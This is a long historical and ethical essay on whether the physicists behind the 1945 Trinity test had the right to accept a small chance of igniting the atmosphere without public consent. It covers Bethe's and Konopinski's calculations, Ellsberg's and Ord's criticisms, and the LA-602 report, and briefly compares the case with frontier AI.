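# Whether scientists may accept a small chance of global catastrophe without public consent: the first atomic test and frontier AI

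## The first atomic test and the question of who may take a risk for everyone

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, one of the physicists planning the bomb had asked whether such an explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth and kill everything on it. His colleagues did calculations, most of them decided it could not, and the work went on. The public did not know about the bomb or the question. After the story came out, people began to argue over whether the scientists had the right to decide this among themselves. The same dispute has now arisen over artificial intelligence. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that some of those who warn that AI could cause human extinction work, or used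 to work, at the companies building the most capable systems.

### Who ran the project

Time's *Atomic Age Manhattan District* traces the American effort to an informal committee on uranium that President Franklin Roosevelt appointed in the autumn of 1939. In October 1941 Roosevelt invited British nuclear physicists to work in the United States, and by June 1942 the programme had grown enough for the War Department to take it over. The Army gave it a deliberately misleading name, the Manhattan Engineer District. Historians call it the Manhattan Project.

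General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project from September 1942 and answered to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who answered to the president. Groves reported on the test to Stimson in a top-secret paper, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and was Oppenheimer's superior in 1942, before Los Alamos existed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists in government, headed the civilian bodies that oversaw wartime research. The president was the only one of these people who held elected office.

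According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, by the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021), about half a million people worked for the project at one time or another, and the great majority had no idea what it was for. One Albuquerque firm put 200 men to work on the test site for thirty days at a stretch, and neither the men nor the firm's owner knew what they were building.

### Teller's question

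In July 1942 Oppenheimer brought a handful of theorists to Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) names eight of the guests. They included Edward Teller, a Hungarian émigré; Hans Bethe, a German émigré who had worked out how the sun fuses hydrogen; and Emil Konopinski, a younger physicist who had held a fellowship under Bethe before the war. According to the usual account, the group soon agreed that the bomb would work and spent the rest of its time on a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb.

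An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. The new idea was a bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which also releases energy. In a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller walked into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air. If a bomb could make heavy hydrogen fuse, perhaps it could do the same to nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

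Atmospheric ignition, the feared event, would have been a self-sustaining nuclear reaction rather than a chemical fire. The bomb would have heated the surrounding air until its nitrogen nuclei fused. That fusion would have heated the air beyond it, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere and killing everyone on Earth.

Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to report in person, so he took the train from Berkeley to Michigan, where he and Compton, his superior, discussed it at Compton's lakeside holiday house. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, as Bethe did. The magazine Nautilus instead has Oppenheimer leaving from Los Alamos in July 1943. By Compton's later account, they agreed that they needed firmer evidence that a runaway reaction would not occur, but that they should keep working in the meantime because German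 physicists might be building a bomb of their own.

Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem. According to a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, he came back about an hour later and said "rubbish". In Bethe's own, slightly less abrupt account, he found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. Konopinski later did much fuller calculations at Los Alamos, which Bethe thought settled the matter well before the test.

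Bethe said in the interview that Compton never saw his calculations, nor Konopinski's better ones, and that the idea continued to haunt Compton for years. If so, the senior scientist to whom Oppenheimer had reported the danger never looked at the work that was supposed to rule it out. Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later and was somewhat impatient with a story he thought was nonsense, so he may not have remembered exactly what Compton had read.

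Few documents on the question are known from before the test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written a report in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, has found only references to it. AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the idea had "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", so that every so often an official noticed it and sent the question back down the chain of command.

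### The test

Los Alamos built two kinds of bomb. The simpler one, which used uranium, was used in the war without a full test. The other squeezed a ball of plutonium with high explosives, and few of the scientists trusted it enough to drop it untested. The date of the test was set for political reasons. President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted Truman to know by then whether the weapon worked.

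On the last evening before the test, Enrico Fermi, another Nobel laureate and an associate director of the laboratory, jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Those who heard him understood that he was joking. Groves was annoyed at first but, Carr recounts, later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

The bomb went off at about half past five in the morning. Conant, watching from ten miles away, had expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and stayed. The next day, in *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, which the National Security Archive has published, he wrote that he first thought the "thermal nuclear transformation of the atmosphere" had actually occurred. He added that people had once discussed this as a possibility and had joked about it a few minutes earlier. The physicist Emilio Segrè briefly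 had the same thought, according to his recollection in Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025). Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind and that he worried only that the bomb would be a dud.

Conant's notes date from the day after the test, not decades later, and they establish that at least one senior official in Washington's research administration already knew of the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His fear during the explosion is not evidence about the physics, because he was a chemist and anyone lying under such a bright light might have feared the worst.

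The Army had drafted false press releases in advance. One reported an exploding ammunition dump, and another, for use if fallout forced an evacuation, said the dump contained gas shells. On 17 July newspapers across the region carried the ammunition story, with an assurance that nobody had been hurt.

The test did expose some people to a lesser danger, radioactive fallout. The Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, lived on a ranch about twenty miles from the explosion, near a canyon where fallout was heavy. The Army had tried to map every household in the area but missed theirs. Its doctors found the family the day after the test, decided not to move them for the time being, and noted that rain had probably washed fallout into their drinking water. Louis Hempelmann, the project's chief of radiological safety, put their dose over six weeks at 49.4 roentgens, the unit then used for radiation.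 Carr points out that this was well under the project's limit of 75 in two weeks, which three doctors had set two days before the test, but a worker at an American nuclear site today may receive only about 5 in a year. Decades later, Hempelmann said that he and his colleagues had been "just damn lucky."

### How the public found out

After Hiroshima, the government acknowledged the test. A War Department release (1945) described the storm before dawn, the steel tower and the two billion dollars spent. The public learned more slowly, and bit by bit, that scientists had considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

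The question surfaced first among scientists. In early 1946, as the Navy and Army prepared more tests, one of them under water, the Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether the sea might ignite. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but as an outsider he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He mostly feared, as Wellerstein explains on Restricted Data, that the public would one day learn how flimsy the argument for safety had been and turn against science altogether. The letter went up to Groves. That same month Bethe published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on whether air or water could explode, so a careful reader of that small journal could have met the question eight months after Trinity.

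The formal report on the calculation, by Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It is often taken to have established that the test was safe. Wellerstein thinks its reasoning was probably much like what the scientists had relied on in 1945, but he cannot be sure. The report remained secret until 1973 according to Nautilus, or 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke.

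Most people who heard the story heard it from Compton, who told it in a 1956 memoir, or from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. By then it was too late for the public to decide whether to take the risk, because the first atomic test and the first hydrogen bomb tests had already happened.

### Risk, consent and authority

Suppose a woman on the ground floor of a block of twelve flats reroutes her own gas pipe. She is handy, and the job will probably go well, but a bad joint could bring down the building. She is engaging in *risk imposition*, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

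She could first explain to every neighbour what might go wrong, and go ahead only if they all agreed. That would be *informed consent*, which means agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. Each person can give this consent only for themselves, so eleven neighbours cannot give it for the twelfth.

The residents could instead put the decision to a vote. If the building's rules bind the losers, a majority in favour amounts to *collective authorisation*, the approval of a risk by a body or vote on behalf of everyone affected, including those who disagree. They may not need a vote if they have already appointed a manager to look after the pipes. The manager has a *mandate*, which is authority to take a decision on behalf of others, given by them or by institutions that represent them. But a mandate to look after the pipes may not extend to knocking out a supporting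 wall.

The Ratliffs did not consent to the fallout, because nobody told them about it. It is harder to say whether the Army had a mandate to expose them, since it was acting for an elected government in wartime, and governments do put their own citizens at risk in wars. The case for a mandate to risk igniting the atmosphere is weaker, because that would also have killed Brazilians, Swiss and Indians, who had no part in choosing the American government.

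Consent matters even when the risk is worth taking. Suppose a surgeon repairing a hernia notices a growth that will probably cause trouble in ten years. Removing it now carries a very small risk of death but would spare the patient a worse risk later, so the odds favor removing it. But the patient will be awake in an hour and can be asked. If the surgeon removes it without asking, the patient has a legitimate complaint even if the operation is a complete success, because the surgeon risked the patient's life without permission.

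### Four questions

Much of the argument about Trinity goes wrong because people answer one question and suppose they have answered another. There are at least four.

Bethe said flatly that there was no chance of catastrophe. If he was right, and if the scientists had good grounds for believing this in July 1945, they had no risk of ignition to impose and there is little left to dispute. The second condition matters a great deal, because even if ignition was impossible, the scientists may not yet have ruled it out.

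Whether the purpose justified the risk may depend on the year. In 1942 the scientists feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, and from then on the test served the war against Japan and Truman's position at Potsdam. Someone could think a given chance of disaster acceptable to counter a German bomb but not for these later purposes.

The size of the chance and the value of the goal may not settle who was entitled to decide, as with the surgeon. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later turned against the weapons, held that no one was entitled to gamble with all human life, however good the odds. Others reply that the project was lawful, that the president headed it, and that a government at war needs no further permission.

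The project could have consulted others without holding a referendum, which would have revealed the secret weapon to the enemy. It could have shown the calculation to an outside physicist, or put the question to the president or to the British, who were partners in the work. The project was also less secret than it seemed at the time, because Los Alamos had four Soviet spies on its staff. Carr thinks one of them was probably close enough to hear the countdown.

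## Ellsberg's argument that the scientists had no right to gamble

Daniel Ellsberg worked on American plans for nuclear war before he campaigned against it. After studying economics at Harvard and serving as a Marine officer, he joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. There he investigated who could actually launch American nuclear weapons, and learned that President Eisenhower had secretly delegated that authority to several commanders. In the spring of 1961 he drafted the Pentagon's guidance for general nuclear war.

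At about the same time, Ellsberg wrote a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asking how many people would die if they carried out their existing war plans. In *Excerpts from The Doomsday Machine*, he puts the total at roughly 600 million, counting only those whom American weapons would kill. He knew many of the planners, drank beer with some of them, and thought them normal, capable and patriotic.

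His doctorate, also from Harvard, was about how people decide when they do not know the odds, and it discussed a problem now called the Ellsberg paradox. Suppose an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", although no single guess about the number of black balls makes both choices sensible. People seem to dislike an unknown chance more than a known one. The chance of atmospheric ignition was unknown, since nobody had set off an atomic bomb before.

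In 1971 Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page study of American decisions in Vietnam. The government charged him with twelve felonies, which carried up to 115 years in prison, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. He had also copied his nuclear papers and meant to release them next. According to Undark, his brother hid them in a compost heap and then in the local dump, where a tropical storm destroyed them. Ellsberg finally told the nuclear story in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), working from memory, his notes and documents the government had since released. Chapter 17 is about atmospheric ignition.

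### The argument in steps

Ellsberg repeated the chapter's case in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. The scientists knew in July 1945 that they were gambling. Most of them thought ignition very unlikely, but they had not shown that it was impossible.
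2. They were gambling with all life on Earth, down to the microbes.
3. Only a small circle knew, so nobody outside it could weigh the danger against the benefit, or object.
4. The original reason for haste had gone. Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat.
5. So even a one-in-a-million chance was too high.

He put the conclusion a little more gently in the interview. He said that taking "even a one in a million chance of this happening was not justifiable", and added that it was problematic to say the least.

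Ellsberg's argument depends heavily on whether the scientists knew they were gambling. He wrote that most histories describe atmospheric ignition "incorrectly, as having been proven to be a non-problem" well before the test. His main source was David Hawkins, the project's official historian. In a passage from Ellsberg's book that *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) reproduces, Hawkins told him firmly that the scientists never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. Even if they had, according to the passage, the experimenters among them would have known that the calculation might contain an error or leave something out, a possibility usually called *model error*. Ellsberg believed that Fermi worried about this, and cited a remark in which Fermi put the chance at ten percent. Bethe always denied that there was any chance.

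Hawkins's statement is weaker than it sounds, because no calculation about the physical world can bring a chance to exactly zero. Even an engineer who has checked every beam of a bridge cannot prove that it will stand. Ellsberg's argument requires the scientists to have had doubts beyond those that apply to any calculation in physics. If Fermi was serious, at least one of them had such doubts, but if he was joking, it is much harder to show that they "knew they were gambling."

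Ellsberg sometimes argued for a stricter limit than one in a million. Near the end of the book he considers nuclear winter, the worldwide cold and famine that smoke from burning cities might cause, and asks what chance of it would be acceptable in order to keep today's arsenals. He tries five percent, one percent and three in a million, the limit Compton supposedly set for ignition. Then he writes, "Why is anything other than zero remotely acceptable?"

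Taken as a general rule, that would forbid almost everything, because nobody can prove that even a new vaccine has no chance of ending the human race. But Ellsberg says the chance can be zero in this case, since the United States and Russia could dismantle most of their weapons within a year. He accepts that nobody can eliminate the chance of a terrorist bomb in one city. His objection is best read as applying to risks of extinction that people could avoid by not doing something. Trinity fits this reading, because the Army could have removed any chance of ignition by not detonating the bomb.

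### Two complaints

Ellsberg thought the gamble at Trinity was not worth taking and that the scientists had hidden it from the people entitled to decide. He tended to make these two complaints together.

If the test had taken place in 1943, with a German bomb a few months away and a one-in-a-billion chance of igniting the atmosphere, many people would say that the gamble was worth it. But the scientists would still have kept the risk from the president. Good odds don't answer the objection that they lacked permission, just as they don't excuse a surgeon who removes a growth without asking the patient.

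If Oppenheimer had sent Truman a frank memorandum about the risk in July 1945, and Truman had read it carefully and ordered the test, the scientists would have concealed nothing from the president. Ellsberg would still have said that defeating Japan, which was already beaten, was no reason to risk life on Earth.

So either complaint can be valid without the other, but both fail if the scientists had already ruled out ignition. Physicists have no duty to tell the president about every alarming idea they quickly refute.

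Ellsberg is less clear about who was entitled to decide. In the interview he complains that Truman did not know, which suggests that Truman could have given permission. Elsewhere he wanted the scientists to bring in Congress and the public. In the book he asks whether any nation has the right to hold a capability that threatens the existence of all the others. The only other former official he knew of who had raised that question was Robert Kennedy. Kennedy had meant to end his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis by discussing what, if anything, gives a government the moral right to bring all people "under the shadow of nuclear destruction", but he was murdered before he could write that part.

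If no government has the right to take such a gamble, telling Truman about the risk would not have justified the test. Ellsberg's complaint about secrecy is easier to defend as the more modest claim that people who work for an elected government should at least tell its head that they may be about to end the world.

### Germany's surrender

Ellsberg did not blame the scientists for starting work on the bomb. In an interview with The Real News Network, he called their fear of a German bomb plausible because scientists in Germany had discovered uranium fission in late 1938 and were somewhat ahead of everyone else. But he stressed that the Americans were assuming a German programme existed, without direct intelligence of one. Germany largely gave up its effort in June 1942, just as the American project was getting started.

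Ellsberg said the British had worked this out by the early autumn of 1944. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos who had joined only because he feared a German bomb. Rotblat asked to leave. By Ellsberg's account, the authorities let him go but threatened him with deportation, and possibly prosecution, if he told his colleagues why. Ellsberg thought that if Rotblat had told them anyway, they would have begun arguing about the purpose of the bomb that autumn. They waited until Germany fell in May 1945, when it was too late to have much effect.

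After Germany surrendered, the scientists worked harder than before. Many years later, Ellsberg spoke on the phone to one of them, Wilson, who started crying and said he was ashamed that he had not quit when Germany was out of the war.

When the interviewer objected that the work had begun as a race with Germany, Ellsberg answered that "you could develop and not test". This is a fair point, since only exploding a bomb might ignite the air, but it commits him to more than cancelling Trinity. The scientists would have had to develop the bomb and never explode one, because dropping the plutonium bomb on Japan untested would have raised the same question about the atmosphere.

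Ellsberg relies on the American commanders for the claim that Japan was nearly beaten. Seven of the eight officers who held five-star rank in 1945, including Eisenhower and MacArthur, believed the bomb had not been needed to avoid an invasion. The exception was George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in July 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the bomb, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. Ellsberg adds that leaders in Washington knew before Trinity that Japan was seeking peace terms through Moscow.

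This is respectable evidence, but much of it dates from after the war, and the scientists did not have it in July. In a second interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg conceded that Oppenheimer and the others did not know about the Japanese approaches and did know that Japanese soldiers were fighting very hard. He also said that the Japanese army wanted further conditions even after both bombs. If the Survey was right, the war might have lasted another three to six months after Trinity, with people dying throughout. Ellsberg thought that the US government could have shortened it by offering to let the emperor keep his throne. He suspected that officials held the offer back until the bomb was ready, but admitted that he had no definite proof of the motive.

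Germany's surrender before the test weakened the case for it only if a good enough reason could justify some chance of igniting the atmosphere. If no reason could, the fear of Hitler would not have justified taking that chance either. Ellsberg held something close to this stricter view, but he also argued that Germany's surrender had weakened the case for the test.

### What Washington knew

Ellsberg was as close to certain as he thought anyone could be that Truman never heard about the danger. In the 2018 interview he went further, saying there was no evidence that anyone at a high level in Washington had learned of a real chance, however small. He seems to have been more cautious in a later talk. According to a listener's notes in *Nuclear Risks*, he said the president had probably never heard of the possibility.

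The best evidence against the broader claim is the physicist Robert Serber's complaint, which AI Impacts quotes, that the idea got into a document that went to Washington. Serber had been at Berkeley with Teller and Bethe in 1942. His remark appears in *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber 1992), an annotated edition of the lectures that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he gave to his fellow scientists there in April 1943. Serber recalled that officials kept coming back to the question and that "the thing never was laid to rest".

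Serber was recalling events from several decades earlier, and he does not name the document or anyone who read it. But if he remembered correctly, officials above the laboratory asked about ignition more than once. Conant's notes from the day after Trinity support his account.

These officials may still not have heard that anyone took the idea seriously. An official who passed the question down was presumably told that the idea was unfounded. If Fermi had serious doubts, officials in Washington heard about Bethe's confidence but not about those doubts. Ellsberg could then make the narrower complaint that the scientists answered when officials asked but left out their disagreement.

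Ellsberg is probably right that nobody told Truman the test might ignite the atmosphere. Truman learned what the bomb was only after he became president, and no known document shows him hearing about the ignition risk. But someone could have mentioned it to him in a meeting without writing it down.

Other warnings stalled before they reached the top of the government. In the spring of 1945 a group of project scientists under James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan. They expected its use to start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Franck, a Nobel laureate, regretted having helped Germany introduce poison gas in the First World War. CERN Courier says the group's Franck Report was written for the secretary of war and President Truman. The government classified it top secret, and leading scientists on the project, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised immediate military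 use. Ellsberg says that Groves held back both the group's recommendations and a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, and that neither reached the president.

The Franck Report and the petition were about using the bomb on Japan, so they don't show what Truman knew about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But they make it more plausible that a warning about that risk could have reached Washington without reaching him.

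### Rabinowitch's proposal

Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, proposed in writing that the scientists tell the press and the public that an enormous new weapon existed and that the country was about to use it, without revealing how it was built. Nothing came of the proposal. Ellsberg said he had never seen another written proposal by a government insider to leak a secret.

Rabinowitch described the episode in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1971, when the FBI was searching for Ellsberg. He wrote that he had spent sleepless nights in 1945 wondering whether to reveal the bomb, and that he still believed it would have been right to do so. Ellsberg, who was in hiding and not reading the paper, did not come across the letter until many years later.

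In Ellsberg's paraphrase, Rabinowitch thought Americans might well have supported using the bomb, but "at least they would have responsibility". He objected to the secrecy itself, without claiming that the public would have chosen better than the scientists.

Ellsberg had a personal reason to think that outsiders could at least discuss such things. During the war, when the project was still secret, a schoolteacher had his class imagine a bomb a thousand times more powerful than any then in existence and write an essay on whether it would be good for humanity.

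Rabinowitch's secret was the bomb itself, not the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Announcing either would have alerted Japan, but that was not a reason to keep the risk from Truman, who already knew about the bomb.

### Hitler's unease

Ellsberg liked to compare the Los Alamos physicists unfavorably with Hitler, drawing on the account of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. In June 1942 Speer told Hitler that an atomic bomb was possible but would probably not be ready within three years, by which time Hitler wanted the war to be over. Speer also told him that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was concerned the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By Speer's account, Hitler disliked the idea that life on Earth might end under his rule. He said that scientists would probably set the world on fire one day, but not in his lifetime, and he killed himself eleven weeks before the Trinity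 test.

Ellsberg said that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was "a factor in Hitler's mind" when Germany did not go ahead. In its introduction to the interview, the network goes further, saying that Hitler ended the programme because it could destroy all life. But the timetable alone would explain the decision. A bomb that would arrive too late for the war Hitler had in mind was a poor use of scarce scientists and materials, so he gave up very little if he also rejected it because of the risk.

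The story also depends on the word of Speer, who published his memoirs after twenty years in prison for war crimes and had reason to try to repair his reputation. It suggests that physicists in Germany had also worried about ignition, but it is weak evidence that Hitler was more careful than Oppenheimer.

### Castle Bravo

Ellsberg had a better example of experts missing something. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of heavy hydrogen and two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, and they left the lithium-7 in because it was hard to separate out. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more neutrons and more fuel for fusion.

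Ellsberg recalled that the designers had put the largest possible yield at about five megatons, equivalent to five million tons of TNT. The bomb yielded fifteen. They had used the lower figure to set the zone that ships had to avoid, and fallout came down outside it. It hit many of the islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which Ellsberg places a hundred miles away. One of the crew died and the others fell ill. The boat's tuna went to market before anyone realised it was irradiated, and the alarm in Japan helped start the movement against nuclear testing.

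Ellsberg saw this as the kind of overlooked reaction that Fermi had feared nine years earlier. The example is strong in one respect, because the designers of Castle Bravo made the mistake despite having far more experience of nuclear explosions than anyone had before Trinity.

The lithium-7 mistake is less informative about ignition. The lithium-7 sat inside the bomb, mixed with heavy hydrogen that the designers had chosen because it fuses readily, and the mistake made the explosion three times as large as their worst case. An error of that size could have been disastrous at Trinity only if the scientists' calculation had left a small margin of safety. The scientists of 1945 also could not have learned from a 1954 test, although they could have known in general that new experiments produce surprises.

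### The first of many gambles

Ellsberg accepted that later tests had shown atmospheric ignition was not a problem. He included the story of July 1945 in his book about nuclear war because he saw in it the "original readiness to gamble with nuclear disaster" that leaders of the nuclear powers had shown ever since. In the 2018 interview he said that leaders and scientists had been "taking gambles like that ever since without telling us".

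The next gamble was the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, as members of a government advisory committee, wrote that such a weapon was evil in itself and proposed that the United States not test one unless the Soviet Union did first. Truman decided to build it. According to Ellsberg, the diplomat Dean Acheson persuaded the scientists on the committee that it would be unpatriotic to resign or tell the public why they objected. They kept quiet, and Fermi and Bethe went on to work on the bomb.

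The Joint Chiefs later ordered their staff never to mention the main war plan by name in letters to the office of the secretary of defense, in case a civilian asked to see it. The plan treated any armed conflict with Soviet forces as general war, in which the United States would attack every city in the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg writes that Eisenhower chose to accept the risks of this system and "to impose them on humanity and all other forms of life", and that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon did the same. He thought that none of them wanted to carry out the plan, and that they maintained the risk so they could threaten to do so.

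In these cases, as at Trinity, a few people accepted a danger to everyone for the sake of their own country, and the public did not know. Another parallel was the risk of error in the models. Planners had counted deaths from blast and fallout since the 1950s, but until 1983 they ignored the smoke from burning cities, which Ellsberg believed would block the sun and starve nearly everyone. The scale of that effect is still uncertain. Ellsberg acknowledged that a Los Alamos study had challenged the predictions for a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and that scientists did not know exactly how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

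The comparison is less exact for the dangers themselves. The chance of ignition at Trinity depended on the physics of nitrogen, and one explosion largely settled it, whereas the chance of nuclear war depends on false alarms, frightened officers and presidents in a crisis, and recurs every year. Someone could agree with everything Ellsberg wrote about the arsenals and still think that Bethe had ruled out ignition in an afternoon. Trinity can still show how a small group behaves when it has a secret and a deadline, if Ellsberg is right about what the scientists believed.

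### How Toby Ord's criticism differs

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, also criticises the decision in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He writes that Compton decided in 1942 that the scientists must never make their bombs unless they reached "a firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes this condition from the book. Ord also reports that Fermi calculated that ignition was unlikely but still worried about "undiscovered phenomena" at temperatures nobody had produced. Salisbury CND's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), a copy of the CounterPunch article, includes this passage.

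Ord's criticism concerns how well the scientists knew what they claimed to know. The project's leaders had demanded a reliable answer, and Fermi, one of its best physicists, was not sure that they had one. Ellsberg shares the worry about Fermi's doubt, but his argument also relies on the secrecy and the state of the war, while Ord's does not. Compton set his condition when he believed that Germany might be ahead, so Germany's surrender does not affect whether the scientists met it.

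Ord also counts a larger loss than Ellsberg, who writes mainly about the people and animals who would die. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives great weight to all the generations who would never be born. Counting them makes a mistake in the calculation far worse, and so raises the standard of proof the scientists should have met before the test. Truman's approval could not have met that standard for them, because he could not check the physics.

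## The defence that the danger was ruled out and the project authorised

Hans Bethe held that atmospheric ignition was physically impossible and that the scientists knew this well before July 1945, so there was no danger for anyone to consent to. For people less sure that Bethe was right, defenders of the project add that two presidents had backed the bomb, Congress had paid for it, and it was the physicists' job to judge whether a test was safe.

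### Heating and cooling

The fullest calculation now public is LA-602, an August 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. They asked whether a patch of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. If it did not, the reaction would die out, however violently it had started.

Nitrogen nuclei rarely fuse, because each contains seven protons and positive charges repel each other. They get close enough to fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. In the reaction that most worried the authors, two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, known as an alpha particle. This releases roughly a tenth as much energy as the fission of one plutonium nucleus.

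Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimated the danger. It assumed that any two nuclei that came into contact with enough energy would react, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the one that produces magnesium.

The cooling comes mainly from electrons. In air that hot, the electrons have come loose from their atoms and draw heat from the nuclei. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation, which carries energy away because the air is transparent to it.

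The authors compared how fast the air would lose energy with how fast fusion would supply it at each temperature. At lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times greater than the gains. The gap narrowed as the air got hotter, until at around a hundred billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The authors called this narrowing the "only disquieting feature" of their result.

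A margin of 1.6 is thin for a calculation about the end of the world. Heating depends directly on how readily nitrogen fuses, so if the true fusion rate had been more than 60 percent higher than assumed, heating would have exceeded cooling at that temperature. But the assumed rate was already close to the worst case.

A real bomb would also leave the air far cooler than that. In his public article on the question, Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees and the centre of an ordinary star at about twenty million. He wrote that even inside a star, the most likely reactions take millions of years, at least a hundred trillion times too slow for an explosion. His margin is much larger than 1.6 because he considered what an actual bomb would do, while Konopinski and his colleagues considered whether air could burn at any temperature.

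### The size of the hot region

A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. An alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction travels about 57 metres before losing its energy. If the hot region is much smaller than that, the alpha particles escape into cold air instead of heating the nitrogen around them. The paper therefore takes a ball of air 57 metres in radius as the smallest that could keep the reaction going.

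To heat that ball to the dangerous temperature, a bomb would have to completely fission well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all of the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, most of which did not fission. The authors also estimated that at most one percent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air, because the rest would leave as radiation. On these figures, Trinity fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred million. Their summary, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, puts the volume of a large enough bomb at more than 1,000 cubic metres, equivalent to a cube more than ten metres on each side.

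They also considered an easier case, in which the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen nuclei. These stop much sooner than alpha particles, so a ball about seven metres in radius might be enough. But that reaction releases less energy, so it would fall even further short of offsetting the cooling, and heating even the smaller ball would take the complete fission of a few tonnes of material.

With a bigger bomb, another effect would limit the reaction. In a large hot region, radiation collides with electrons on its way out and takes still more energy from them, which physicists call the inverse Compton effect. The paper predicts that this would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

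### What the authors left open

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the last page of their report than in its summary. They thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they allowed a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

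The physicists had shown that the reaction they feared most would not spread in the way they could calculate, but they had not proved that the air could never burn. Ellsberg's supporters can fairly quote this page against Bethe's later insistence that the matter was closed.

Still, the concession does little to close the gap between Trinity and a bomb large enough to be dangerous. Some unfamiliar kind of burning might have started more easily, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not name one. Much of their caution makes more sense as advice about future hydrogen bombs, which they thought might be more dangerous than fission bombs because less of the energy would escape as radiation.

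### What the scientists knew by July 1945

A report from August 1946 can justify a test in July 1945 only if the scientists already had its main results, and they probably had most of them.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb decision, traces the scare to Teller's first equations for that weapon. These were so rough that they implied it might ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust. According to this history, better calculations had removed the problem by the time of the Berkeley meeting in 1942. Bethe remembered the alarm starting at Berkeley, but he also blamed poor approximation. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he recalled finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and said he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

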